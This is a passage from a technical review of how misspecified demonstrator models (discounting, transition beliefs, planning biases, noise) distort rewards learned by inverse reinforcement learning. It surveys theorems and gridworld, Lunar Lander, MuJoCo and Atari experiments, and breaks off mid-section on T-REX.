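*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* replaces the yes-or-no test of whether two rewards are equivalent with a STARC distance between them. The learner's model f is ε-robust to the demonstrator's actual behaviour g if every reward the learner could infer lies within ε of the true one. For the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models, this holds exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the true one.

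The short-sighted walker fails this test, because its behaviour fits only rewards that value the kiosk at least 81% as much as home. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the demonstrator passes a similar test, in which a nearby reward must explain its behaviour. It proves that the learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual estimation error.

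A demonstrator can fail the test even if its policy is always very close to the one the model predicts. For any continuous model, such as the Boltzmann or soft-optimal model, Skalse and Abate prove that no bound on the difference between the policies, however small, guarantees a reward distance below the maximum of 1.

A demonstrator with β = 1 choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.01 picks the better one 50.25% of the time. A slight habit of favouring the other action could reduce this to 49.75%, and the learner would infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate accept that this would not matter much if it happened only when rewards were close to zero. But it can also happen with large rewards, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping and still leave only tiny differences between actions.

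Errors in the discount factor produce a similar reversal. In an example adapted from the paper, a traveller can go straight to a destination for a reward of 0 or take a two-step detour. The first step of the detour gives 89.5 and the second gives −100. A demonstrator with γ = 0.89 values the detour at 89.5 − 89 = 0.5 and, with β = 1, takes it 62% of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the detour is worth 0.5 more than the direct route. But with γ = 0.9 and the true reward, the detour is worth 89.5 − 90 = −0.5, so the learner has ranked the routes the wrong way round.

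If the two discount factors are closer together, a reversal requires a finer balance between the early gain and the later cost, but some reward always produces one. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, the typical distance between unrelated rewards. This holds in every environment where actions have any effect, and for every model that potential shaping leaves unchanged. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so a researcher is unlikely to know the right factor exactly.

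A wrong belief about transitions is just as damaging. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Reward X gives 1 for each of these three moves and −1 for their mirror images to the left. Reward Y gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under X and Y. If the grid were not slippery, X would favour going right and Y would favour going left. A learner that wrongly assumes there is no slipping sees the demonstrator going right and infers a reward like X, even if the true reward is Y.

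These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward is enough to break the guarantee. Restricting the possible rewards can restore it. For instance, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong does no harm. Skalse and Abate also show how to get a guarantee that holds with high probability, by proving robustness on a set of rewards that probably contains the true one. But they do not estimate how often serious errors would occur for realistic rewards.

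### Small biases that mislead on one data set

Hong and colleagues ask the same question with different measures. They describe the reward with parameters θ. The demonstrator follows a policy π*, but the learner assumes a policy π̃ and chooses the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most likely under it. The reward error is ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², the squared distance between the learned parameters and the true parameters θ*. They do not use the loss of return, because the environment where the reward will be used may be unknown, and some environments magnify small differences between rewards.

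The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the model error. It is the average of log(π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s)) over the demonstrator's actions, where π* is the demonstrator's policy and π̃ is the modelled policy, and it is zero when the two agree. If a demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions and the model predicts a 57% to 43% split, the divergence is about 0.01.

Their Theorem 2 shows that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the learned reward. It applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any data set and any positive limit on the model error, however small. There is always a demonstrator whose divergence from the model stays below the limit in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible. This holds even though the theorem requires each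 recorded action to be the demonstrator's most likely choice in that state.

The proof adds a narrow spike to the demonstrator's probability density at each recorded action, but only when the reward has its true value. A narrow enough spike contains almost no probability, so it barely affects the divergence, but it makes the recorded actions far more likely under the true reward. The learner's model doesn't include these spikes.

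Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1, where the reward is

r(a) = a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ).

Suppose a demonstrator chooses a number, and the reward favours high numbers when a parameter θ is near 1 and low numbers when θ is near 0. The learner assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator. If θ is below 0.001, however, the actual demonstrator's probability density is a billion times higher than the model predicts in an interval 10⁻¹² wide around 0.99. When the data set consists of the single choice 0.99, the learner infers a θ close to 1 although the true value is close to 0. This error occurs even though the divergence between the actual demonstrator and the model is only about 0.01.

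This demonstrator would choose a number in that interval only about six times in 10,000. The theorem fixes the data first and then constructs a bias to match, so a new data set from the same demonstrator would probably not mislead the learner in this way. Hong and colleagues therefore think the problem is unlikely to arise in practice.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Theorem 3 gives a positive result under two conditions. The first is identifiability, meaning that only one set of parameters fits the data best under the correct model. The second is that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. Then

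average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The average on the left is over data sets, and the one on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits, with the true reward. Reducing the model error therefore lowers the bound on the reward error. The bound does not include sampling error, because Hong and colleagues define θ* as the parameters the correct model would infer from the same data.

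With unlimited data, the learner chooses the parameters θ̃ that fit best. Because of log-concavity, any other parameters fit worse by at least c/2 times their squared distance from θ̃. The true parameters can fit worse than θ̃ by at most the KL divergence, because no model predicts the demonstrator better than the demonstrator's own policy. The true parameters are therefore close to θ̃ when the KL divergence is small.

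The limit on the error depends heavily on c. Suppose the unknown parameter is the difference in reward between two actions, and β = 1. If the difference lies between −2 and 2, then c is 0.105 and a divergence of 0.01 limits the error to 0.44. If it lies between −5 and 5, then c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.7. The guarantee is weaker for larger differences because the demonstrator rarely picks the worse action, so its choices hardly change as the difference grows.

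Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the value of going up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks, and a demonstrator who usually goes up could have a low or a high θ.

Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular biases. If the demonstrator plans with the wrong transition probabilities, the average divergence is at most

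2·|A|·R_max·Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and Δ is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action. If the demonstrator is short-sighted and plans with γ* while the learner assumes γ̃, the limit is

2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be far too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards up to 10 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the second limit is 73, whereas even a model that gave each of the demonstrator's actions a one-in-a-million chance would have a divergence of only 14.

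### Tests in grids and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the demonstrator model cause only small reward errors in practice. They began with three eight-by-four grids containing walls, lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint. The goal had a reward of 3, the waypoint 1 and the lava 0, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The learner knew everything except the goal's reward, which it had to choose from 64 values between 1 and 4. They calculated how often each demonstrator visited each state instead of sampling walks, so there was no sampling error.

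Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal along dangerous routes. Others used too low a discount factor and preferred the waypoint. In all three grids, the reward error was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. In one grid, the reward error and the divergence both rose especially fast as the demonstrator's belief about slipping became less accurate. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the inaccuracy of the belief was.

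The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, and actions were continuous. The learner modelled the demonstrator as a near-optimal policy trained with soft actor-critic. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways and did not steer far enough to reach the pad. Others were agents whose training had stopped early. The relationship between divergence and reward error was similar to that in the grids.

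For the last test, Hong and colleagues collected games from 10 people, using a version with discrete actions that was easier to play, and trained a single policy to imitate the pooled games. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The imitation policy served as the demonstrator, and the learner's model of it was a mixture of that policy and the near-optimal one. As the share of the imitation policy in the model increased, both the divergence and the reward error fell. The error also grew with the divergence when they kept the learner's model fixed at the near-optimal policy and gradually made the demonstrator more like the human players.

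These results support the optimistic view for the biases and tasks that Hong and colleagues chose, but each test had only one unknown reward parameter, which avoids most of the ambiguity in IRL. The human test was also favourable because the learner's model moved directly towards the policy that generated the data. A researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model of people does not know that policy, and may improve some predictions while making others worse. Discrete actions also rule out the narrow spikes behind Theorem 2.

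### How both sets of results can be true

The traveller's detour shows how the same mistake can be small by Hong and colleagues' measure and very large by Skalse and Abate's. Suppose the learner is given the second step's reward of −100 and has to infer only the reward for the first. Because it assumes γ = 0.9 instead of 0.89, it infers 90.5 when the true reward is 89.5. The squared error is 1, which is small for a reward of about 90. The STARC distance is also 1, but this is the largest possible value, because the learner ranks the only two routes in the wrong order. A planner that follows this ranking loses 0.5, which is the most it can lose in this environment but little compared with the rewards on the detour.

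Hong and colleagues' bound concerns one true reward and averages over data sets and visited states, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every permitted reward. The ranking of the two routes reverses only if the first step's reward is between 89 and 90. If that reward were equally likely to be anything from 80 to 100, this would happen 5% of the time, or 0.5% of the time with a true discount factor of 0.899. Some permitted reward still reverses the ranking however close the discount factors are, so the worst-case guarantee fails.

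The error can be much larger when the reward is not identifiable. If the learner knows neither reward on the detour, it can determine only that the first plus 0.9 times the second equals 0.5. Rewards of 0.5 and 0 fit as well as 90.5 and −100, but are very far from the true values of 89.5 and −100. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward is identifiable. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest that future work use a better measure of the distance between rewards.

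## Gridworld experiments: random errors and systematic errors

Worst-case theorems don't show how often serious errors happen in practice. Small gridworlds are useful for studying this because researchers can solve them quickly, repeat experiments many times and vary one kind of error at a time.

### Three kinds of error on a five-by-five grid

Perdikis tested this in a 2023 bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, using the five-by-five grid and the recipes described earlier. Each data set had 200 walks, and each test was run 100 times. The table shows how much the recovered reward differed, as an average percentage, from the reward recovered from error-free walks rather than from the true reward. It also shows the number of runs in which a route planned for the recovered reward missed the goal.

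| Kind of error | Highest level tested | Change in reward at that level | Runs out of 100 that missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | p = 0.8 | about 120% | none below 0.7, 2 at 0.7, 17 at 0.8 |
| Persistent distortion of the policy | p = 0.4 | about 35% | some at 0.05, more from 0.15 upwards |
| Bad walks mixed with perfect ones | q = 0.8 | just over 60% | none |

Persistent distortion changed the reward least but was the only kind of error that caused failures at low levels, so the size of the change is a poor predictor of whether the reward still works. The size of the change also varied widely between runs with persistent distortion but barely varied between runs with either of the other two kinds of error.

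### Why random actions did so little harm

Random actions don't change which action is chosen most often. Suppose one of the four actions in a square is best. At p = 0.7, the walker takes it 47.5% of the time (30% on purpose and 17.5% by chance) and takes each of the others 17.5% of the time. At p = 0.8, it takes the best action 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. With 300 visits to that square, the gap of 20 percentage points at p = 0.8 has a standard error of about 4 points, so the best action is still easy to identify.

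The gap does narrow with noise, however, as the log odds of the best action against any one of the others fall from 3.6 at p = 0.1 to 1.0 at p = 0.7 and 0.7 at p = 0.8. MaxEnt IRL treats log odds as differences in value, so it infers a flatter reward from noisier walks. The failures at p = 0.7 and 0.8 may have occurred because the inferred reward was so flat that chance variation could make another square look better than the goal. Perdikis does not examine the failed runs, so this explanation is tentative.

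The mixed data sets were milder than they sound, because the walker still takes the best action on half the steps of a bad walk. Random actions give the same error rate at p = 0.67. Even a data set made up entirely of bad walks would therefore have had a lower error rate than the one at which random actions first caused a failure. The lack of failures at q = 0.8 doesn't show that MaxEnt IRL can cope with contributors who are badly wrong on most steps or who have a different goal.

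Persistent distortion can change how the actions rank by probability. Perdikis's optimal policy is random, so in some square it might go right 40% of the time and up 30%. Resetting "right" to 25% puts it below "up". (The earlier example, in which a wrong action could only tie with the best one, assumed a policy that always makes the same move.) All 200 walks come from the same altered policy, so collecting more would only add evidence for the reversed order.

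At p = 0.05, the recipe resets about five of the 100 action probabilities in the grid. These few changes could cause a failure if they make the walker turn back or bump into a wall in one particular square. Extra visits to that square then appear throughout the data set, and the learner may assign it a higher reward as a result. Perdikis's version of MaxEnt IRL adjusts rewards by multiplying them by positive factors, so a reward that starts positive never becomes negative. A planner can then collect more reward by circling a favoured square than by finishing the walk, much like the walker that stayed in a corner to collect a constant reward.

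The levels of the three kinds of error are not directly comparable because p and q measure different things. For a deterministic policy, persistent distortion at p = 0.4 produces wrong actions 31% of the time, averaged over squares, compared with 30% for random actions at the same p. This suggests that the persistence of the errors, rather than their number, caused the damage. But the match is only approximate for Perdikis's random policy, and the thesis does not report how much return each demonstrator lost.

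Reaching the goal is also an easy test. The grid had no penalties or obstacles, and the recorded walks continue until they reach the goal, so the goal appears in nearly all of them, however erratic the walker is. Having no failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Perdikis concludes that MaxEnt IRL tolerates random actions on up to 70% of steps, but this applies only to finding the far corner of an open grid.

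### Random actions in larger grids

Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) tested random actions on a 20-by-20 grid in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as part of a study of whether the order of demonstrations affects how fast a MaxEnt learner improves. They gave the learner 100 demonstrations from different starting squares and repeated the process about 200 times with different initial weights. The error in the table is 100 times the distance between the learner's feature counts and those of a teacher who makes no mistakes.

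| Random actions | One at a time, random order | One at a time, best first | Whole batch at each step | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 8.9 | 2.5 | 14 | 6.3 |

With 10% random actions, the errors barely change in most columns. With 30%, the error nearly doubles for demonstrations in random order and triples for the whole batch. Putting the best demonstrations first almost removes this increase. The learner's step size shrinks as 1/t, so the first demonstration has 100 times the influence of the hundredth, and this order gives the worst demonstrations very little weight.

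However, the teacher needs the true reward to put the demonstrations in that order. A self-paced learner avoids this requirement by starting with the demonstrations that its current reward makes likely and gradually admitting more surprising ones. This more than halves the error at 30%. A learner whose initial reward is wrong risks favouring demonstrations that agree with that reward. Troussard and colleagues report that neither ordering method beat its baseline when the learner used an adaptive optimiser, so part of the benefit comes from the fixed schedule of shrinking steps.

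These errors do not measure how well a learner recovers the reward. Noisy demonstrations have different feature counts from perfect ones, so a learner that fits the noisy ones exactly still has a positive error, however good its reward is.

The demonstrators in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Wang and Klabjan, 2018) are opponents. Two predators chase two prey on a five-by-five grid, which gives 390,625 possible positions. The predators' reward at each step is minus the distance from the most isolated prey to its nearest predator, and the prey receive the negative of that reward. Optimal play here means a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better if only it changes its strategy.

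Wang and Klabjan trained neural networks to play close to equilibrium and then added errors. With probability ε, set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, a player's move turned 90 degrees to one side, or a player who meant to stay put moved instead. At ε = 0.2, all four players made their intended moves on only 41% of steps. A sideways turn is a mild error, though, because it never reverses the intended direction.

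Wang and Klabjan's learner alternates between finding an equilibrium for its current reward and adjusting the reward to shrink the gap between the demonstrators' performance and that equilibrium. It does not assume a Boltzmann demonstrator. From 32,000 ten-step recordings with ε = 0.1, it recovered a reward that correlated strongly with the true one, and its policies played nearly as well as the true equilibrium. They report that the method recovered rewards and policies robustly at different noise levels. But all the errors were random, so the experiment does not test whether the method can handle an error that a player habitually repeats in the same position.

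### Biases built into the planner

Chan and colleagues studied systematic errors more directly, using the earlier table's eight recipes for changing how a demonstrator plans. They first used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, where each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states. Leaving any of three states gives a reward, and each reward has four possible values, which gives the 64 candidates mentioned earlier. The demonstrator starts in a state without a reward and takes 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner knows exactly how the demonstrator plans.

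With 30 steps, every type of error except prospect bias had at least one setting that let the learner infer the reward better than it could from a perfect planner. Optimism at ω = 3.16 did best, followed by illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann at β = 10. The name "illusion of control" is misleading here, because any n below 1 makes the demonstrator underrate its control. With n = 0.1, it plans as if a move with an 80% chance of success had only a 53% chance.

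This result compares the best setting of each recipe with perfect planning, so it establishes only that a bias can help inference. A typical bias may not help, since many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The differences between recipes were highly significant, but the test included more than 800,000 observations, so even tiny differences would have been significant.

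### Why a known bias can be informative

A perfect planner changes its behaviour only when a change in the reward makes a different action best. In the nine-square grid, a perfect walker goes home as long as the kiosk is worth less than 8.1, so it takes the same route whether the kiosk is worth 2 or nothing. A walker that looks only two moves ahead can't see home from the starting square, so it goes to the kiosk whenever the kiosk is worth more than zero. If the learner knows the walker is short-sighted, it can infer from the route whether the kiosk has a positive reward.

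Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a five-by-five grid with holes that carried a 10-point penalty and two reward squares worth between 0 and 4. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time. When one reward was 4 and the other was 0 or 1, a perfect planner always took a detour round a hole to the larger reward. A planner that looked five steps ahead went to the smaller reward if it was 1 but not if it was 0, so its behaviour revealed the smaller reward's value, which the perfect planner's behaviour did not.

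Optimism was informative for a different reason. A perfect planner near a hole moved away from it regardless of which reward was larger. An optimistic planner took the risk and headed for the larger reward, so its move revealed which reward that was.

The advantage depends on which rewards the learner is trying to distinguish. If the kiosk is worth either 7 or 9, the learner can tell which from the perfect walker's route but not from the short-sighted walker's, which goes to the kiosk either way. Chan and colleagues' theory has the same limit. They prove that some deterministic planner can reveal the reward completely while a perfect planner reveals nothing, but their example assigns each candidate reward its own policy, like a code, and nobody would expect a person to behave that way. Their result for Boltzmann demonstrators, described earlier, concerns a more ordinary kind of imperfection.

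A driving simulation also tested short-sightedness. A car merges into a lane between two slower cars, and the learner must infer which of four weights the driver places on keeping up speed. The driver repeatedly plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner is given that number. Without any observations, the log loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity to the true weights | Return from the recovered reward |
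|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged in much the same way under all four weights, so the learner learned almost nothing. With a shorter horizon and a high enough weight on speed, the driver left the road to overtake the car in front. For a horizon of 3, the log loss was almost exactly ln 2 = 0.693, which is the loss from dividing the four weights into two pairs. For a horizon of 5, it was almost exactly 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.824, the loss from separating one weight from the other three. The swerve therefore seems to show little more than whether the weight is above some threshold.

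The last two columns come from a second algorithm, which fits a single set of weights. Chan and colleagues started it from the true weights, which a learner would not have in practice, to avoid poor local solutions. The best horizon also depended on the measure. The weights recovered with a horizon of 3 were closest to the true ones, but the reward recovered with a horizon of 5 produced the higher return.

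### When the learner treats a bias as noise

In the next experiment, the demonstrators kept their biases but the learner assumed that all of them were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The learner's inference could then be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. The loss from using the wrong model was far larger than the differences in inference between biases when the learner modelled them correctly.

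The two-step walker shows how demonstrations can make a learner's estimate worse. Suppose the kiosk is worth 2, the learner initially gives equal probability to 2 and 9, and each walk counts as a single choice between going home and going to the kiosk. Going home returns 7.29, while going to the kiosk returns 1.8 if it is worth 2 and 8.1 if it is worth 9. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 therefore expects a walk to the kiosk 0.4% of the time in the first case and 69% of the time in the second. After one walk to the kiosk, it gives the true value a probability of only 0.6%, and its log loss rises from 0.69 to 5.1. Each further walk to the kiosk increases the loss.

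Part of the harm comes from the learner's confidence. With β = 0.1, the loss after one walk would be 0.88, and with β = 0 the learner would keep its prior. Chan and colleagues' comparison therefore shows the danger of assuming a fixed, fairly high β. A learner that estimated β might do less badly, but it still could not recognise short-sightedness, because β changes only how strongly the model favours better actions.

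In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited number of planning steps, also did less harm than treating either as noise. These results fit the more optimistic results of Hong and colleagues, in which small modelling errors caused small reward errors. But Chan and colleagues tested only biases they had defined themselves, so one of their models was always exactly right.

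### Learning the bias from data

A researcher who cannot list people's biases might try to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that models errors only as random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

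They simulated five biases on random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven reward squares, some of them negative. Moves could slip sideways.

- A naive discounter values immediate rewards too highly and doesn't foresee temptation. It sets out for a large reward, passes a smaller one and stays there.
- A sophisticated discounter has the same preferences but anticipates the temptation, and takes a longer, riskier route to avoid it.
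- An overconfident planner exaggerates the chance of the most likely outcome and takes shortcuts beside penalties.
- An underconfident planner makes the opposite mistake and takes wide detours.
- A myopic planner sees only nearby rewards.

The experiments also included an optimal planner and a noisy version of each of the six planners, made with the Boltzmann rule, for a total of 12 demonstrators. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations from each. Each demonstration was a complete policy for one grid, which gives far more information than a few recorded paths would.

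The learner represents the demonstrator's planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward as inputs and outputs a policy. The learner matches the network's policies to the demonstrator's by adjusting the network if the rewards are known, or by adjusting the reward if the network is fixed.

Algorithm 1 uses 7,000 grids with known rewards to train the network, then freezes it and infers the rewards of the remaining 1,000. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 biased policies. Starting the network near optimal planning assumes that the demonstrator is reasonably competent.

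For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator and used it without learning the demonstrator's actual bias. They also replaced the network with soft value iteration, which solves the soft Bellman equations directly. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner collects when it plans with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns below each average the published scores over six demonstrators.

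| Learner | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1, known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2, no known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner works better overall than assuming one when every learner uses the network. But for the six demonstrators without noise, neither algorithm does noticeably better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six are biased. The gains are clearest for the noisy discounters, where Algorithm 1 scores 98.5% on the naive version and 98.8% on the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the network that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator.

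The scoring method helps explain this. In a podcast interview with Filan, Shah said that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator that eventually gets there reveals this square even if it takes a strange route, so a learner can ignore the bias and still score well. The test is therefore a poor measure of how accurately the algorithms recovered the smaller rewards. Most methods that assumed near-optimal planning scored lower with the noise-free myopic demonstrator than with the other biased ones, as one would expect if it sometimes never reached the best square.

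### Why the learned planners fell short

On the optimal demonstrator, exact soft value iteration scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. The exact planner also scored between 96% and 99% on four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, although it did not model their biases. For these four, the network's approximation errors lowered scores more than the exact planner's wrong assumption about the bias did.

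The exact planner's score fell to 8.7% on both the noisy optimal demonstrator and the noisy overconfident one, close to the results of the network that assumed optimality. The planner probably allowed for too little randomness. The 98% figure therefore shows how much accuracy the network lost on one demonstrator, not what an exact planner achieves in general. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner with each demonstrator's actual bias and noise, which would have shown how much there was to gain from learning them.

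One source of error was the network's limited depth. It performed ten rounds of updates, each of which passed reward information only to nearby squares, while opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart even without walls. Shah told Filan that the network could represent exact value iteration only with a long enough horizon, and he thought his was too short. He had already added a layer after working out by hand that the original design could not plan optimally. The network's mistakes also directly affect the inferred reward, because the learner compensates for them when it adjusts the reward to make the network's output match the demonstrator.

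The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified would remain even with better planning. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on optimal policies, Algorithm 2 scored 2.6%, about the same as a random reward. The score was identical for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred reward hardly depended on the demonstrations. Yet this version predicted behaviour best, so a researcher who chose between the models by their predictions would have picked one with a useless reward. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with initial training. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, partly because several actions often tie for best.

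Known rewards helped Algorithm 1 less than Shah had expected, and it beat Algorithm 2 by only about three points on average. Algorithm 2 started from optimal planning, while Algorithm 1 had to learn everything about the planner, including basic competence, from the 7,000 grids with known rewards. Shah and colleagues did not test a combination of the two algorithms.

Later work studied the value of knowing a bias separately from the difficulty of learning it. Shah and colleagues attributed the small benefit in their experiment to their neural planner being inaccurate, so Chan and colleagues used exact planning to measure how much a correct model could help. They found a large benefit, but they supplied the model rather than learning it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) returns to training on tasks with known rewards.

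Known rewards are harder to obtain from people than from programs. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets double the chance of winning and should be worth exactly twice as much as one. This holds for people who weigh probabilities correctly, but many of the biases a researcher would want to learn are mistakes about probability.

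## Experiments in simulated control tasks and games

Simulated running robots and Atari games have too many states to list, so researchers represent both the reward and the policy with neural networks. The demonstrator is usually a partially trained agent. Such an agent makes several kinds of error, so it is hard to tell which kind caused the learned reward to be wrong.

Suppose a robot should run as fast as it can, up to 10 metres per second, but a half-trained demonstrator runs at 3. A learner that tries to reproduce this behaviour and can assign any reward to any speed will infer a reward that peaks near 3. An agent trained on that reward will also run at about 3, because going faster would lower its return. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) extends the earlier result about matching feature counts to several demonstrators.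 If MaxEnt IRL pools equal amounts of data from each, the fitted policy earns exactly the average of their returns.

A planner that uses the learned reward can sometimes do better than the policy fitted with it. For example, random actions barely move a robot, so a learner restricted to rewards proportional to speed would infer a small positive weight on speed. An agent that maximised this reward would run as fast as it could. Neural network rewards are not restricted in this way, so methods that try to beat the demonstrator add other information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations, an assumption that random noise makes behaviour worse, or a record of who gave each demonstration.

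### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX). It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking. The learner needs to see only the states, not the actions. If R(i) is the sum of the learned rewards along trajectory i, the model gives the probability that j is better than i as

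P(j better than i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))).

The loss is the sum of −log P over all pairs in which j ranks above i.

For example, suppose three runs cover 1, 2 and 3 metres and the learned reward is w per metre. The returns are w, 2w and 3w, so the loss is

2·log(1 + exp(−w)) + log(1 + exp(−2w)).

The ranking loss is 4.75 at w = −1, 2.08 at w = 0, 0.75 at w = 1 and 0.27 at w = 2. The learner therefore learns a positive reward for distance, and it would give a 10-metre run a return of 10w even though no demonstration went past 3 metres. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

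However, the ranking does not guarantee that the reward extrapolates correctly. A reward of w for each of the first three metres and −w for each metre after that has the same loss, but would make the robot stop after three metres. Brown and colleagues suggest that having many ranked pairs keeps the network from overfitting. But no pair includes a run longer than the best demonstration, so only an experiment can show whether the network extrapolates well.

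### Half-trained robots

Brown and colleagues made their demonstrators by training an agent on the true reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved the policy every five steps during 500 training steps and recorded a trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each saved policy. To vary the quality of the data, they kept only the worst few trajectories and ranked them by true return.

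A dozen trajectories provide only 66 pairs, too few to train a network. Brown and colleagues therefore sampled 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments and gave each segment the rank of its trajectory. This mislabels some pairs, because a bad trajectory can contain a good stretch. They then used PPO to train a new agent on the average reward predicted by five networks, plus the environment's penalty for using too much force. The penalty is part of the true reward, but an agent trained on it alone did not move forward.

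The aim in each of the three tasks is to make a simulated robot (HalfCheetah, Hopper or Ant) move forward as fast as possible without falling. The table gives the distance travelled.

| Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by time | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
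| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

The "ranked by time" column gives results for a version that needs no judge because it assumes that an agent's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. This version worked about as well on HalfCheetah and somewhat less well on Hopper.

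These distances measure the trained policy, so Brown and colleagues tested the reward itself by plotting learned returns against true returns, including those of trajectories much better than any demonstration. When the reward was learned from the worst demonstrations, the two were closely correlated for HalfCheetah and Hopper but less so for Ant. They attribute the failure on Ant to this weaker correlation. The new agent there travelled a distance of 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best of the 40 demonstrations.

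Brown and colleagues also tested the effect of ranking errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the list of nine Hopper demonstrations. Performance held up until about 15% of the 36 pairs, or roughly five, were in the wrong order. Random swaps are a milder test than the counterexample described earlier, in which missing comparisons led a ranking method to the wrong reward no matter how much data it had.

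### High scores with a poor reward

Brown and colleagues ran the same procedure on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partially trained agents. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network so that it could not rely on the displayed score. In a second version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos and picked the better player, and the most common of six answers for each pair replaced the true ranking.

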